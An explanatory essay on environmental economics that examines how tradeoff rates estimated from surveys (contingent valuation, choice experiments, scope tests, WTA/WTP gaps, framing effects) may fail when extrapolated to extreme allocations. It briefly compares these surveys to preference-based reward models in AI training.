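# Extrapolating local tradeoff rates between goods to extreme allocations

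## What a tradeoff rate is and how people are asked for one

A tradeoff rate is the amount of one good that a person would give up for one more unit of another. Government economists use these rates to weigh the benefits of a regulation against its costs, and AI developers fit something similar when they train a system on people's preferences. In both cases people usually judge fairly small changes to a situation they know. Extrapolating a local tradeoff rate means applying it beyond those changes, in the extreme case to a world with a great deal of one good and almost none of another.

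A survey on water pollution gives a typical example of a local rate. In *Valuing Changes in Aquatic Biodiversity and Recreation with a Nationwide Survey*, Moore, Parthum and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to vote on programmes that would improve the lakes, rivers and streams in some region and raise the voter's taxes for five years. The survey included six such votes, and 6,567 people completed it. A programme could raise two scores, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The recreation score described how suitable the water was for boating, fishing and swimming. The biodiversity score was the number of species of insects, snails and other small water animals in a water body, as a percentage of the number that would live there under the best conditions. From the votes, the economists estimated that an average household would pay $10.70 a year for one more point of biodiversity in its home watershed,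 and $6.11 a year for one more point of recreation.

These numbers are useful to an agency considering a modest clean-up. They hold for water close to home, in a region with about 1,680 square miles of water surface, a biodiversity score of 70 and a recreation score of 65. At a distance of 50 miles, the figure for biodiversity drops to $2.72. No programme on offer raised either score by more than seven points. Respondents never voted on anything like stopping biodiversity from collapsing from 70 to 5, though an analyst could multiply $10.70 by 65 and estimate that a household would pay about $700 a year for it.

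### The rate as a slope

An allocation is a full description of how much of each good there is. In the water survey, it consists of the two scores and the money the household has left to spend. The status quo is the allocation people are in, or are told to assume, when they give their judgments. The estimates depend on how finely the description separates the goods. In *Getting off the ladder*, Lupi, Herriges and colleagues (2023) found that folding several water-quality measures into a single index can lower the estimated benefits of a clean-up, and that the estimates can differ substantially even for very small changes.

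Economists call the tradeoff rate the marginal rate of substitution and picture it with an indifference curve. On a graph with water quality on the horizontal axis and money on the vertical axis, an indifference curve joins all the allocations that a person ranks as equally good. The tradeoff rate at any point is the steepness of the curve there. If U(x, y) measures how well off a person is with x units of water quality and y units of money, the rate is (∂U/∂x) / (∂U/∂y), the gain from a little more x divided by the gain from a little more y.

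Suppose a person's utility is U = xy, where x is water quality and y is money. The rate is then y/x. With 10 units of each good, this person would give up one unit of money for one of water quality. An allocation with 2 units of water quality and 50 of money lies on the same curve, since the product is again 100, but the rate there is 25 units of money for one of water quality, because water quality is scarcer and money more plentiful.

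A weighted sum cannot represent such a change. It multiplies the amount of each good by a fixed weight and adds the results, W = w₁x + w₂y, so its tradeoff rate is w₁/w₂ at every allocation and its indifference curves are parallel straight lines. For the person just described, the sum x + y has exactly the right tradeoff rate at 10 units of each good, and near that point it ranks small changes almost correctly. But it also gives the same value to 10 units of each good as to 20 units of money and no water quality, although U falls from 100 at the first allocation to zero at the second.

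Survey evidence suggests that people's tradeoff rates depend on the starting point. Barncard (2023), in *Clearer picture of watershed quality helps people put dollar values on improvements*, reports on a survey of 2,000 households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers, in which researchers graded watersheds on six levels of human disturbance. Households were willing to pay about $300 a year in tax for a gain of one level nearby, and closer to $500 if the gain would bring the water to the second-best level, at which it is fit for swimming. Daniel Phaneuf, one of the economists, added that a small gain is worth less where the water is already good than where it is poor. The value of a one-level gain can therefore shrink as conditions improve and still jump at a threshold people care about, and a fixed weight per level would miss both effects.

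Moore and colleagues assumed that well-being depends on the logarithm of each score, so they did not use a weighted sum of the two scores either. Their assumption makes the rate inversely proportional to the score. The $10.70 for a point of biodiversity at a score of 70 becomes $21.40 at 35 and about $8 at 93, the lowest and highest starting scores in the survey. A logarithm is more plausible than a straight line, but the shape of the curve is still the analysts' choice.

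### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Most surveys express the rate in money, in one of two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get a good. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least money a person would take to give a good up, or to go without an improvement. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, define both by asking what sum would leave the person exactly as well off. Let v(q, y) be the well-being a person reaches with an amount q of the good and an income y, and let the good improve from q₀ to q₁. Then:

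- v(q₁, y − WTP) = v(q₀, y)
- v(q₁, y) = v(q₀, y + WTA)

WTP is the amount that, once paid for the improvement, leaves the person as well off as they were before. WTA is the amount that makes up for going without the improvement. Both depend on the starting and final levels of the good, the person's income and the prices of everything else. A WTP figure therefore describes one particular change from one particular allocation. Income also limits WTP but not WTA (Mariel 2021, *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments*), and in practice the two amounts often differ greatly.

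### From votes to weights

Contingent valuation is the oldest of the survey methods. Researchers describe a good and ask people what they would pay for it, or how they would vote on it at a stated cost. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when the economist Howard Bowen proposed polling a representative sample instead of holding a real vote on public goods. By 2011, a bibliography of such studies had more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries, according to *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis.

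Careful surveys of this type are long. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, cites the questionnaire on the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ran to 39 pages, not counting the maps, photographs and show cards. Respondents need to understand the problem and the government's plan, believe the plan would work, and accept that everyone would have to pay if it went ahead. They also need to think their answers might influence the decision. Carson argues that under those conditions a yes-or-no question gives people the same incentives as a binding ballot, and economists can treat the answers much like votes.

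To turn votes into a value, researchers show different taxes to different people at random and record how many vote yes at each. They then fit a curve, most simply the logit:

P(yes at tax t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bt)))

Carson and Hanemann derive this curve from a model of the individual voter. A person votes yes if they would be better off with the programme and the tax than with neither. The constant a is the well-being the programme adds, b is the well-being each dollar adds, and a random term covers everything about the voter that the researcher cannot see. Half the voters say yes at the tax t where a − bt = 0, so the median WTP is a/b.

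Suppose the fit gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.01. The median WTP is 1.5 / 0.01 = $150. The curve predicts 73 percent support at a tax of $50, 50 percent at $150 and 18 percent at $300. If the programme raises a water score by five points, the rate is $30 a point. Dividing by five is already a small extrapolation, because people voted on all five points together and may not value each point equally.

This logit predicts that 18 percent of people would vote against the programme even at a tax of zero. Replacing t with its logarithm removes this implausible prediction, but makes the average WTP infinite whenever b is 1 or less. The median is finite in both versions, which is one reason to report it.

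### Choice experiments

Contingent valuation puts a price on a whole programme, while a choice experiment values its attributes separately. Respondents choose repeatedly between bundles that differ in several attributes, one of which is usually cost. The OECD's *Discrete choice experiments*, from the same handbook, sets out the standard analysis. Researchers assume that the well-being from a bundle is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random term, and they find the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The tradeoff rate between an attribute and money is then the weight on the attribute divided by the weight on cost. The size of the fitted weights depends on how erratic people's choices are, but this scales every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

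The rate can be calculated from real data in the water survey, where each vote was a choice between the status quo and a bundle of two scores and a tax. In one version of the fit, the coefficient on biodiversity (in logarithms, per thousand square miles of water) was 1.303 and the coefficient on cost was 0.00325 per dollar, a ratio of about 401. Multiplying this ratio by 1.68 thousand square miles and dividing by the score of 70 gives roughly $9.60 a point. The version that Moore and colleagues prefer gives $10.70, and a simpler one that ignores correlations between a person's tastes gives $8.83. These rates differ by up to a fifth, even though they come from the same votes and apply at the centre of the survey's range.

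Some people's answers can't be used to calculate a rate. The OECD chapter describes a 2014 experiment in which 1,200 Italians were shown pairs of scenarios for new nuclear power plants, with lower electricity bills as compensation, and could choose one or reject both. About 23 percent rejected both every time, which shows only that the reductions on offer, at most 30 percent of the bill, were not enough to win them over. In the water survey, the economists removed 54 people who said that cleaner water was important "no matter how high the cost" and voted accordingly, along with 116 who wanted cleaner water but objected to paying any extra tax for it. Such exclusions are reasonable for estimating a rate, but they mean that the published rate describes people who were prepared to trade at the prices shown.

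An experiment's design can build in constant weights before anyone answers. The attributes in the Italian study allowed 576 combinations, which the researchers reduced to 64 pairs, eight for each respondent. Reductions like this save effort, but they make it impossible to detect some or all interactions between attributes, which are cases where the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. The researchers did let the value of distance from the plant vary in steps. But where a design rules out interactions, researchers have assumed rather than found that an attribute has the same weight at every level of the others, because the data could not have shown otherwise.

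### Comparisons in machine learning

AI developers face a similar problem when they want a system to produce what people prefer and cannot write the preference down as a formula. A common solution is to show a person two outputs, for example two answers to the same question, and to ask which is better. From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward function, which assigns a score r to any output. The usual statistical model is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

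P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the referendum curve with the difference in reward in place of a − bt, and developers fit it the same way, by making the recorded answers as probable as possible. The attributes normally don't include a price, so the reward has no natural unit, but it still implies tradeoff rates. If people like both accuracy and brevity in a response, the rate between them is the ratio of how fast the reward rises with each.

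The reward function is usually a neural network, which can represent curved indifference curves. Its tradeoff rates may therefore differ from one output to another, but the comparisons constrain them only for the kinds of output people compared. If developers score several qualities separately and add the scores with fixed weights, the tradeoff rates between those scores are the same everywhere.

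### The argument against extrapolated weights

An optimizer is a procedure or system that searches for the allocation with the highest score on some objective. The case against giving fitted weights to a powerful optimizer runs as follows:

1. People form their judgments about tradeoffs near the status quo.
2. Those judgments depend on how the question is framed.
3. Weights fitted to the judgments inherit both limits.
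4. A powerful optimizer moves to allocations far from the status quo.
5. So the weights may carry little information about what people value at the allocations the optimizer reaches.

The seven-point limit in the water survey illustrates premise 1. The OECD handbook recommends these methods, but its chapter on contingent valuation supports premise 2 in general terms by describing the estimates as contingent on the scenario and the questions asked. Experiments can show how large this effect is and whether good design can remove it. Premise 3 is a statistical claim, which would fail if a well-chosen curve or a broad enough set of questions could recover the missing information. Premise 4 depends on who is using the weights and for what. The argument does not apply to an agency that values a three-point improvement in a river, because that improvement is within the range of the survey. But a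 weighted sum tends to push an optimizer towards extremes.

Even if weights from ordinary choices are a poor guide to extreme allocations, people's direct intuitions about those allocations could be worse. Each premise needs its own test. The first test below is whether the values people state respond to the amount of a good at all.

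## Whether stated values rise with the amount of the good

Someone who wants a good should be willing to pay more for a larger amount of it. Economists call this scope sensitivity, and they usually test it by describing different amounts to separate random samples and comparing average willingness to pay. The test matters for tradeoff rates because a rate is a stated value divided by an amount. If people state about the same value for any amount, the rate depends mostly on the amount the researchers chose to describe.

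### The waterfowl survey

The best-known failure of the test comes from a survey that Exxon paid for after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to use a contingent valuation study to claim damages, and it hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. The team asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia about migratory waterfowl that die in open ponds of waste oil (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*). A new regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Shoppers wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the nets.

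About 400 people completed each of three versions, which differed only in the number of birds the nets would save. The researchers removed 29 percent of the answers, mainly those that gave no number or gave zero as a protest.

| Birds saved a year | Share of the flyway's birds, as described | Usable answers | Mean WTP | Median WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | 288 | $80 | $25 |
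| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The differences between the versions were not statistically significant, but the implied payment per household fell from 4 cents a bird in the first version to less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. An analyst who multiplied these rates by the 8.5 million waterfowl in the Central Flyway, the migration route in question, would conclude that a household would pay $340,000 a year to save them all based on the first version, or $3,740 based on the last.

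Critics of the study point to the percentages in the second column. A shopper who looked at these instead of the counts would have seen three small shares, two of them almost the same. Desvousges and colleagues included the percentages because people in earlier focus groups tended to calculate them on their own. The true shares also differ a hundredfold, from about 0.02 to 2.4 percent. So the wording helps explain how shoppers could have missed the difference in scale, but we still don't know what they would have paid if they had noticed it.

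Another possible explanation is that the shoppers estimated what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them, as many participants had in the interviews before the survey. Someone who does this has no reason to give a higher figure for more birds, since the ponds and nets are the same in every version. Several other interviewees worried about children falling into the ponds. The team changed the questionnaire to address both problems but could not check what each shopper had in mind.

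### Moral satisfaction and the embedding effect

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had raised the problem at a government workshop in 1984. He presented a graph of what Toronto residents would pay to preserve fish stocks, and argued that they would pay only slightly more for all the lakes in Ontario than for those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. In 1992, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. If saving 2,000 birds provides about as much of this feeling as saving 200,000, people will offer about the same amount for either.

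Kahneman and Knetsch also described an embedding effect, in which people value a good less when it is part of a larger package than when it stands alone. Carson (1997) reprints the results of their telephone survey in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. People who valued only better rescue equipment and personnel offered $123 on average. A second group first valued disaster preparedness as a whole, at $152, and allotted $75 of it to equipment and personnel. A third group started with environmental services in general, at $136, and allotted only $14 to equipment and personnel. The value of equipment and personnel varied almost ninefold depending on which good people valued first, although the three groups gave similar values to the first good.

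Economic theory predicts some of this. A person who has already paid for a package has less money left and may already have substitutes for the next item. Carson adds that people who heard about "environmental services" had little reason to think these included disaster preparedness. But theory does not predict how large the drop should be. It also doesn't solve the problem of fitting a weighted sum, which requires a single weight for rescue equipment, because the survey produced a different weight for each list.

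A person's motive for paying matters for extrapolation, though economists generally care little about it as long as the person really would pay. If people pay to save the birds, it makes sense to calculate a rate per bird and ask how it changes with the number saved. But a rate per bird doesn't measure anything they care about if they are paying for the feeling of having contributed.

### Carson's reply

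Carson accepts that survey answers can be insensitive to scope, but argues that careful design usually prevents this. Kahneman never published a statistical test of the Ontario result, and Carson read the graph as showing that respondents were willing to pay about 50 percent more for all the lakes than for Muskoka. Carson also lists more than 30 studies in which separate samples gave significantly different values to different amounts of a good. In 19 of them, much of the value probably came from people who would never use the good, and critics thought the method was weakest at measuring this kind of value.

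Carson attributes most of the failures to small samples, hurried interviews by telephone or in shopping malls, and programmes that respondents did not believe in. In one Kentucky survey, people valued preserving all of the state's horse farms less than preserving 75 percent of them, probably because they thought the full plan was unrealistic. A pilot survey about toxic substances in fish found no effect of scope, but a clearer version of the questionnaire found one.

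A study of Mono Lake in California suggests that people can follow a description closely instead of simply assuming that more water is better. Respondents valued three successive rises in the water level. They placed a high value on the first, a higher value on the second, and very little on the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers.

Carson also reanalysed the Exxon-sponsored experiments. In one of them, Diamond and colleagues had found no significant difference in WTP to protect three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. Their test ignored the order of the sizes, and WTP rose with size in a regression on acreage. In the same survey, people offered $29 for the largest of the three areas and $79 for all 57 areas in the region, which together are about ten times as large.

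This evidence disproves the claim that people always ignore quantity. It supports the rates less strongly, because a study qualifies for Carson's list if people valued the larger amount significantly more, however small the increase. Schkade and Payne repeated the waterfowl survey with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. After Carson dropped the two largest answers, mean WTP rose steadily with the number of birds, but only from $54 to $88, or 64 percent, for a hundred times as many birds. Carson also found a significant effect in the original mall data after trimming the extreme answers, but still concluded that the mall survey should probably count as a failure.

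Later reviews were less favourable than Carson's. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a count by Burrows and colleagues in which 27 of 59 studies of goods that people value without using them failed a test with separate samples. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) classed just over a third of the studies they reviewed as clear passes. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, objects that their "mixed" category counts against researchers who report several analyses. One of Whitehead's own papers counted as a pass because the published version left out additional analyses that a referee had called "nonsense". This weakens the 2012 review, but it also suggests that published passes are an unreliable guide to how often studies pass the test.

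### The adding-up test

A study passes an ordinary scope test if WTP rises at all. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, economists who had both testified for oil and chemical companies, favoured a stricter test of whether it rises by the right amount. One sample values a programme A. Another reads that A is already in place and values a further programme B. A third values both together. The answers should satisfy:

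WTP(A) + WTP(B, given A) = WTP(A and B)

The equation follows almost directly from the definition of WTP. Let v be well-being and y income. If a is a person's WTP for A, then v(A, y − a) = v(nothing, y). If the person has paid a and would then pay at most b for B, v(A and B, y − a − b) = v(A, y − a). The right-hand side equals the person's original well-being, so a + b must be the most they would pay for both programmes. This holds even if B is worth much less than A once A is in place, so diminishing value can't explain a failure of the equation. But if people give little attention to quantity, they will state nearly as much for each part as for the whole, and the parts will add up to more than the whole.

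The survey does not quite match this derivation, because people who value B have not actually paid for A and so have more money than the equation assumes. Hausman considers this unimportant, because the sums are a small fraction of income. Other economists reply that most household spending is fixed in the short run, which leaves far less to spend on a new programme. Carson cites work by Smith and Osborne in which a standard utility function violates the equation. The test also requires people to believe that A is already in place.

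In 2012, Hausman wrote that contingent valuation had gone from "dubious to hopeless", and argued for rejecting the method altogether, partly because stated values often failed to rise enough with the amount of the good. Carson defended the method in the same journal, while Kling and colleagues found many faults in it but also some uses. Whitehead and three co-authors replied that Hausman had overlooked most of the research since 1994, and that researchers could judge whether a response to scope was plausible without an adding-up test.

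A longer dispute followed over an adding-up test that Desvousges, Mathews and Train published in 2015. They divided a programme of environmental restoration into four parts and found that WTP for the parts added up to more than WTP for the whole. Whitehead replied in 2020 that the data were too poor for the test. In parts of the data, more people had agreed to pay a higher price than a lower one. BP had funded the 2015 study after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, and Whitehead had been a consultant to the State of Florida on its damage claim.

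Desvousges, Mathews and Train listed twelve mistakes in this reply, and Whitehead has admitted one of them, which was treating two estimates as statistically the same because their confidence intervals overlapped. Estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Using a method better suited to such data, Whitehead now puts the 95 percent interval for the whole programme at $234 to $2,062, which contains the four parts' sum of $1,114. This is poor evidence that the values add up, because an interval this wide would also contain sums several times too large or too small. The three critics, using medians, put the parts at $4,904 and the whole at $201. Even that difference is not significant by Whitehead's calculation, so the survey was too imprecise to show whether the values add up.

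Such imprecision is common. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed 52 comparisons between separate samples in surveys that asked each person a single yes-or-no question. Nine were scope tests, and five of those showed no significant difference at the 10 percent level when mean WTP was calculated in one widely used way. Across all 52 comparisons, the share with a significant difference ranged from 26 to 73 percent, depending on the calculation used. Whitehead and colleagues do not judge contingent valuation by these results, and they find that larger samples give more precise estimates. A failed scope test may therefore mean that people ignored the amount of the good, or only that the researchers interviewed too few people.

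### How fast value rises

Because a significance test depends so much on sample size, several economists now prefer to measure the size of the response. Scope elasticity is the percentage rise in stated value for a one percent rise in the amount of the good. An elasticity of 0 means that the amount makes no difference, and an elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion. For two amounts Q₁ and Q₂ with stated values W₁ and W₂, researchers usually divide each change by the midpoint:

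E = [(W₂ − W₁) / ((W₁ + W₂)/2)] ÷ [(Q₂ − Q₁) / ((Q₁ + Q₂)/2)]

A weighted sum has an elasticity of 1 by construction, because it gives every additional unit the same value. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, found that many choice experiments assume this without testing it, because they use a linear model, which returns an elasticity of 1 for any attribute that matters to people at all. Studies that allowed for a curve mostly found elasticities below 1. Exceptions included a study of forest loss from climate change, in which willingness to pay rose faster than the loss, with elasticities of 1.15 and 1.29. In their own survey on the expansion of renewable energy in Norway, Dugstad and colleagues estimated elasticities from 0.13 to 0.58. The estimates depended on the attribute, the region, the statistical model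 and even the unit used to describe one of the attributes.

Another Norwegian survey tested a much wider range of amounts. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020), 1,400 people voted on a tax to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands. Each person read about one of four spill sizes, described by the number of dead birds and seals and the kilometres of soiled coast. Households would pay 1,086 Norwegian kroner a year to prevent the small spill and 1,869 to prevent the very large one. The difference was clearly significant, with an elasticity of 0.27. The average elasticity over all pairs of sizes was 0.18. For the small and very large spills, a method with weaker assumptions about the distribution of WTP gave an elasticity of 0.08 instead of 0.27.

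Even 0.27 is too high, because the midpoint formula overstates elasticity over wide ranges. If the amount of a good rises a hundredfold and its value only doubles, the formula gives 0.34, while a constant-elasticity curve through the same two points gives 0.15. The published Lofoten figures imply that the very large spill soiled at least 50 times as much coast as the small one. A constant-elasticity curve would then put the figure at about 0.14 or less.

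Chung obtained higher elasticities with a narrower range of amounts and a more vivid description. At the London School of Economics, 246 people, most of them students, viewed the Amazon rainforest for nine minutes through a virtual-reality headset or watched the same material on a tablet. They then stated their WTP for two programmes, one protecting 20 percent of the forest and the other 50 percent. The elasticity was 0.588 with the headset and 0.576 with the tablet. Every participant valued both programmes, so some may have raised their second answer just to be consistent with their first, which can't happen when a separate sample values each programme.

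Half of Chung's participants knew that one of their two answers, picked at random, would become a real donation. Their answers were about a fifth as high as those of the other participants. Yet both groups responded similarly to the amount of forest. Moving from 20 to 50 percent of the forest raised the average answer by 57 to 73 percent among the real donors and by 70 to 78 percent among the rest. People can therefore respond sensibly to the amount of a good even when the money value they state for it is wrong by a factor of five.

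### What a given elasticity implies

If the elasticity E is the same at every amount, value follows the curve V = kQᴱ, where Q is the amount and k is a constant. With an elasticity of 0.58, ten times as much of the good is worth 10^0.58, or about 3.8, times as much, so the average value per unit falls to 38 percent of its original level. Using a weight fitted at the original amount would give ten times the value, which is too high by a factor of about 2.6.

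| Elasticity | Value of 10 times as much | Value of 100 times as much | Average value per unit at 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 10 times | 100 times | unchanged |
| 0.58 | 3.8 times | 14.5 times | 14.5% of the original |
| 0.13 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.8% of the original |

The curve is better than a straight line, but using it this way is also an extrapolation. Chung's participants compared amounts that differed by a factor of 2.5, so the elasticity may not hold over a wider range. A tenfold increase is also impossible in the Amazon example, because ten times 20 percent is more than the whole Amazon.

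### Diminishing value or inattention

People may give similar values to small and large amounts because the additional units really are worth less to them. In a giant panda survey by Kontoleon and Swanson, cited by Lopes and Kipperberg, willingness to pay was $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat and almost nothing per hectare by 200 hectares. Dugstad and colleagues note that standard utility functions allow elasticities arbitrarily close to zero, so theory sets no minimum that a valid survey must reach. Burrows and colleagues have proposed a minimum of 0.2, but it has no firm basis in theory or evidence.

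People may also give similar values because they did not take in the amount, did not believe in the larger programme, or were paying for the satisfaction of helping. Lopes and Kipperberg list these possibilities, along with diminishing value, among 13 explanations for insensitivity to scope collected from earlier research. Their own data suggest that disbelief played a part. When they took account of how likely each person thought a spill was, the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills rose from 0.27 to 0.41. At least some of the flatness in the original answers was therefore not due to diminishing value, but the survey doesn't show how much of the rest was.

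An analyst may not need to know which explanation is right for amounts near those in a survey, but the difference matters a great deal for amounts far from them. Suppose that stated values have an elasticity of 0.13 and a planner is considering replacing a programme with one a hundredth of the size. If the answers reflect diminishing value, the smaller programme keeps 55 percent of the value of the larger one. If value is really proportional to the amount and people overlooked the numbers, it keeps only 1 percent.

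## How wording, reference point and the range of options change the rate

Even people who pay attention to the amount of a good may give different rates for the same good depending on how a researcher asks the question. A survey designer has to decide whether to describe a change as a gain or a loss, which prices and amounts to show, and whether to ask for a choice or a number. Some of these decisions can change the rate by a factor of three or more.

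### Buying a good and giving it up

In a typical experiment on reference points, researchers give some participants a coffee mug and ask for the lowest price at which they would sell it, called their willingness to accept (WTA). They ask other participants, who have no mug, for the highest price they would pay for one, called their willingness to pay (WTP). The sellers usually want much more than the buyers offer.

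Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies that compared WTA with WTP for goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. For each of about 200 experiments, they divided mean WTA by mean WTP. The average ratio was 7.17 and the median was 2.60. The average is higher because of a few very high ratios, and it excludes the highest, a ratio of 2,858 from a study of food contaminated with salmonella.

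| Type of good | Experiments | Average WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 46 | 10.41 |
| Health and safety | 32 | 10.06 |
| Ordinary private goods | 59 | 2.92 |
| Lotteries | 25 | 2.10 |
| Earlier or later receipt of money or goods | 39 | 1.95 |

The gap is widest for goods that people never buy in a shop. Agencies need surveys most for these goods, because there is no market price to use instead.

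Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found the same pattern when they included newer studies. Their overall ratio was 3.28, with 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. They analysed the logarithm of the ratio, which gives extreme values less influence, so their averages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also found smaller gaps in more recent studies, and changes in the kinds of study explain only part of the decline.

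In principle, the right measure depends on what people are entitled to. If residents have a right to a clean river, a polluter should have to pay them their WTA. But researchers mostly measure WTP. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* (Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 2020) cites a search of one large database that found 14 times as many WTP studies as WTA studies. Most published rates therefore come from questions about gaining a good, and could greatly understate what people would want for losing it.

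### What economic theory allows

A gap between the two measures is not necessarily a mistake. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory allows any gap from zero to infinity, depending on how easily other goods can replace the one in question. Suppose again that a person's utility is the product of water quality q and money y. If water quality improves from q₀ to q₁, the definitions of the two measures give:

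- q₁(y − WTP) = q₀y, so WTP = y(q₁ − q₀)/q₁
- q₁y = q₀(y + WTA), so WTA = y(q₁ − q₀)/q₀

The ratio of WTA to WTP is q₁/q₀, so it is 1.1 for a 10 percent improvement and 10 for a tenfold improvement. If no amount of money could replace the good, WTA and the ratio would both be infinite. With a weighted sum, both measures equal (w₁/w₂)(q₁ − q₀) and the ratio is always 1, so an analyst who fits a weighted sum is assuming that there is no gap between WTA and WTP.

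Hanemann's argument could explain a wide gap for a unique wilderness, but not for a mug, which costs a few dollars and has close substitutes in shops. The predicted ratio for a mug is therefore very close to 1, but the average for ordinary private goods was nearly 3.

Psychologists usually explain the rest by loss aversion. On this view, people judge a change from a reference point, normally what they have now, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse person therefore has two tradeoff rates at the same allocation, one for gaining a little of the good and one for losing a little. Their indifference curve has a kink at the status quo, and the kink moves when the status quo changes.

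If the gap comes from a lack of substitutes, it helps predict how the rate will change as the good becomes scarcer. If it comes from loss aversion, the higher rate may last only until people get used to having less.

### The highest price offered

Surveys that ask people to vote on a programme at a stated price must set a highest price, and Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, set theirs much higher than usual. They asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware to vote on a programme to protect the red knot, a shorebird that stops in Delaware Bay on its migration. Each person saw one price, a one-time tax payment of between $25 and $10,000. Only 12 percent of respondents had heard of the bird before the survey, but 23 percent of those asked to pay $10,000 voted yes. Support was higher at $3,000 (38 percent) than at $2,000 (21 percent).

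Parsons and Myers calculated mean WTP conservatively. They counted a person who would pay between $200 and $300 as willing to pay $200, and anyone who would pay the top price as willing to pay only that price. They then repeated the calculation as if the survey had stopped at a lower price.

| Top price | Voting yes at that price | Lower-bound mean WTP |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 41% | $102 |
| $500 | 35% | $204 |
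| $1,000 | 25% | $327 |
| $3,000 | 38% | $897 |
| $5,000 | 16% | $1,220 |
| $10,000 | 23% | $2,254 |

If a fifth of people vote yes at a top price of T, they add 0.2 × T to the mean, which is $40 when T is $200 and $2,000 when T is $10,000. In the red knot survey, the top price alone accounted for between 69 and 91 percent of each mean in the table. Nobody saw more than one price, so the high prices can't have influenced how people voted on the low ones. The estimate changed because the researchers counted more of the votes, while the votes themselves stayed the same.

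Economists call this problem a fat tail. Many had switched to lower-bound calculations like this one because fitted curves were so sensitive to the highest prices, but the table shows that these calculations are sensitive to them too. The median was $89 at every top price. A median is enough to predict the outcome of a referendum, but a cost-benefit analysis needs the total value to everyone, which depends on the mean.

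At $2,254 a household, the programme would be worth more than $15 billion to the two states, or between $400,000 and $900,000 a bird. Parsons and Myers do not believe this, and suspect that many people voted yes to show support, without treating the tax as money they would really have to pay. A third of those shown a tax of $10,000 said they had expected to pay less. When the researchers used the taxes people said they had expected, the mean fell to $1,508, and when they gave less weight to uncertain voters, it fell to $1,030. Even $1,030 is ten times the figure for a top price of $200.

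BP America paid for part of the study, but fat tails are also common in other researchers' work. Parsons and Myers found that in about 60 percent of 86 published studies, at least 20 percent of people still voted yes at the highest price in at least one version. Many of these studies would probably have reported higher means if they had offered higher prices.

### The range and scale of the improvement

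In a choice experiment, each person sees several amounts of the good and might judge an improvement against the others. A gain of 15 points could seem large when the maximum is 19 and modest when the maximum is 38. In *The effects of spatial framing and attribute range on the measurement of nonuse values*, Uggeldahl, Lundhede and colleagues (2026) tested for this in a Danish survey that 6,357 people completed.

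The survey was about improving nature in an area of 100 square kilometres, far from the respondent's home. It measured the improvement with the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which compares the abundance of many organisms with their abundance in an undisturbed state. Some respondents saw the improvement expressed as a rise in the index for the area, others as a rise in the average for Denmark, and the rest saw both. Because the area is about 1/420 of the country, a local gain of 4 points is a national gain of 0.01 points, so all three groups were valuing the same programmes. Within each group, about half saw improvements of up to 19 local points and the rest saw improvements of up to 38.

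The rates below are in Danish kroner per household per year for one more local point. They apply to the first 21 points of improvement in open country with an index of 42. At the time, 100 kroner were worth about 13 euros.

| Description of the improvement | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 64.2 | 56.5 |
| Local and national | 43.4 | 43.0 |
| National | 11.4 | 3.3 |

Switching from the local to the national description reduced the rate by a factor of almost 6 with the narrow range. With the wide range the factor was 17, but this figure is unreliable because the estimate of 3.3 kroner is not significantly different from zero. People may have paid less attention to an improvement of a few hundredths of a point, or the mention of Denmark may have reminded them of other places that needed protection.

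The overall value of a programme changed less than the rate did. The fitted model also includes a constant for having any programme at all, which with the narrow range was 548 kroner for the local description and 979 for the national one. If we read the constant as part of what people would pay, a 4-point programme is worth about 805 kroner when described locally and 1,025 when described nationally. A 19-point programme is worth about 1,770 kroner with the local description and 1,195 with the national one. People who saw national figures were still willing to pay for conservation, but cared less about how much of it they got. An analyst who used only the rate per point as a weight would be relying on a number that depends heavily on the description.

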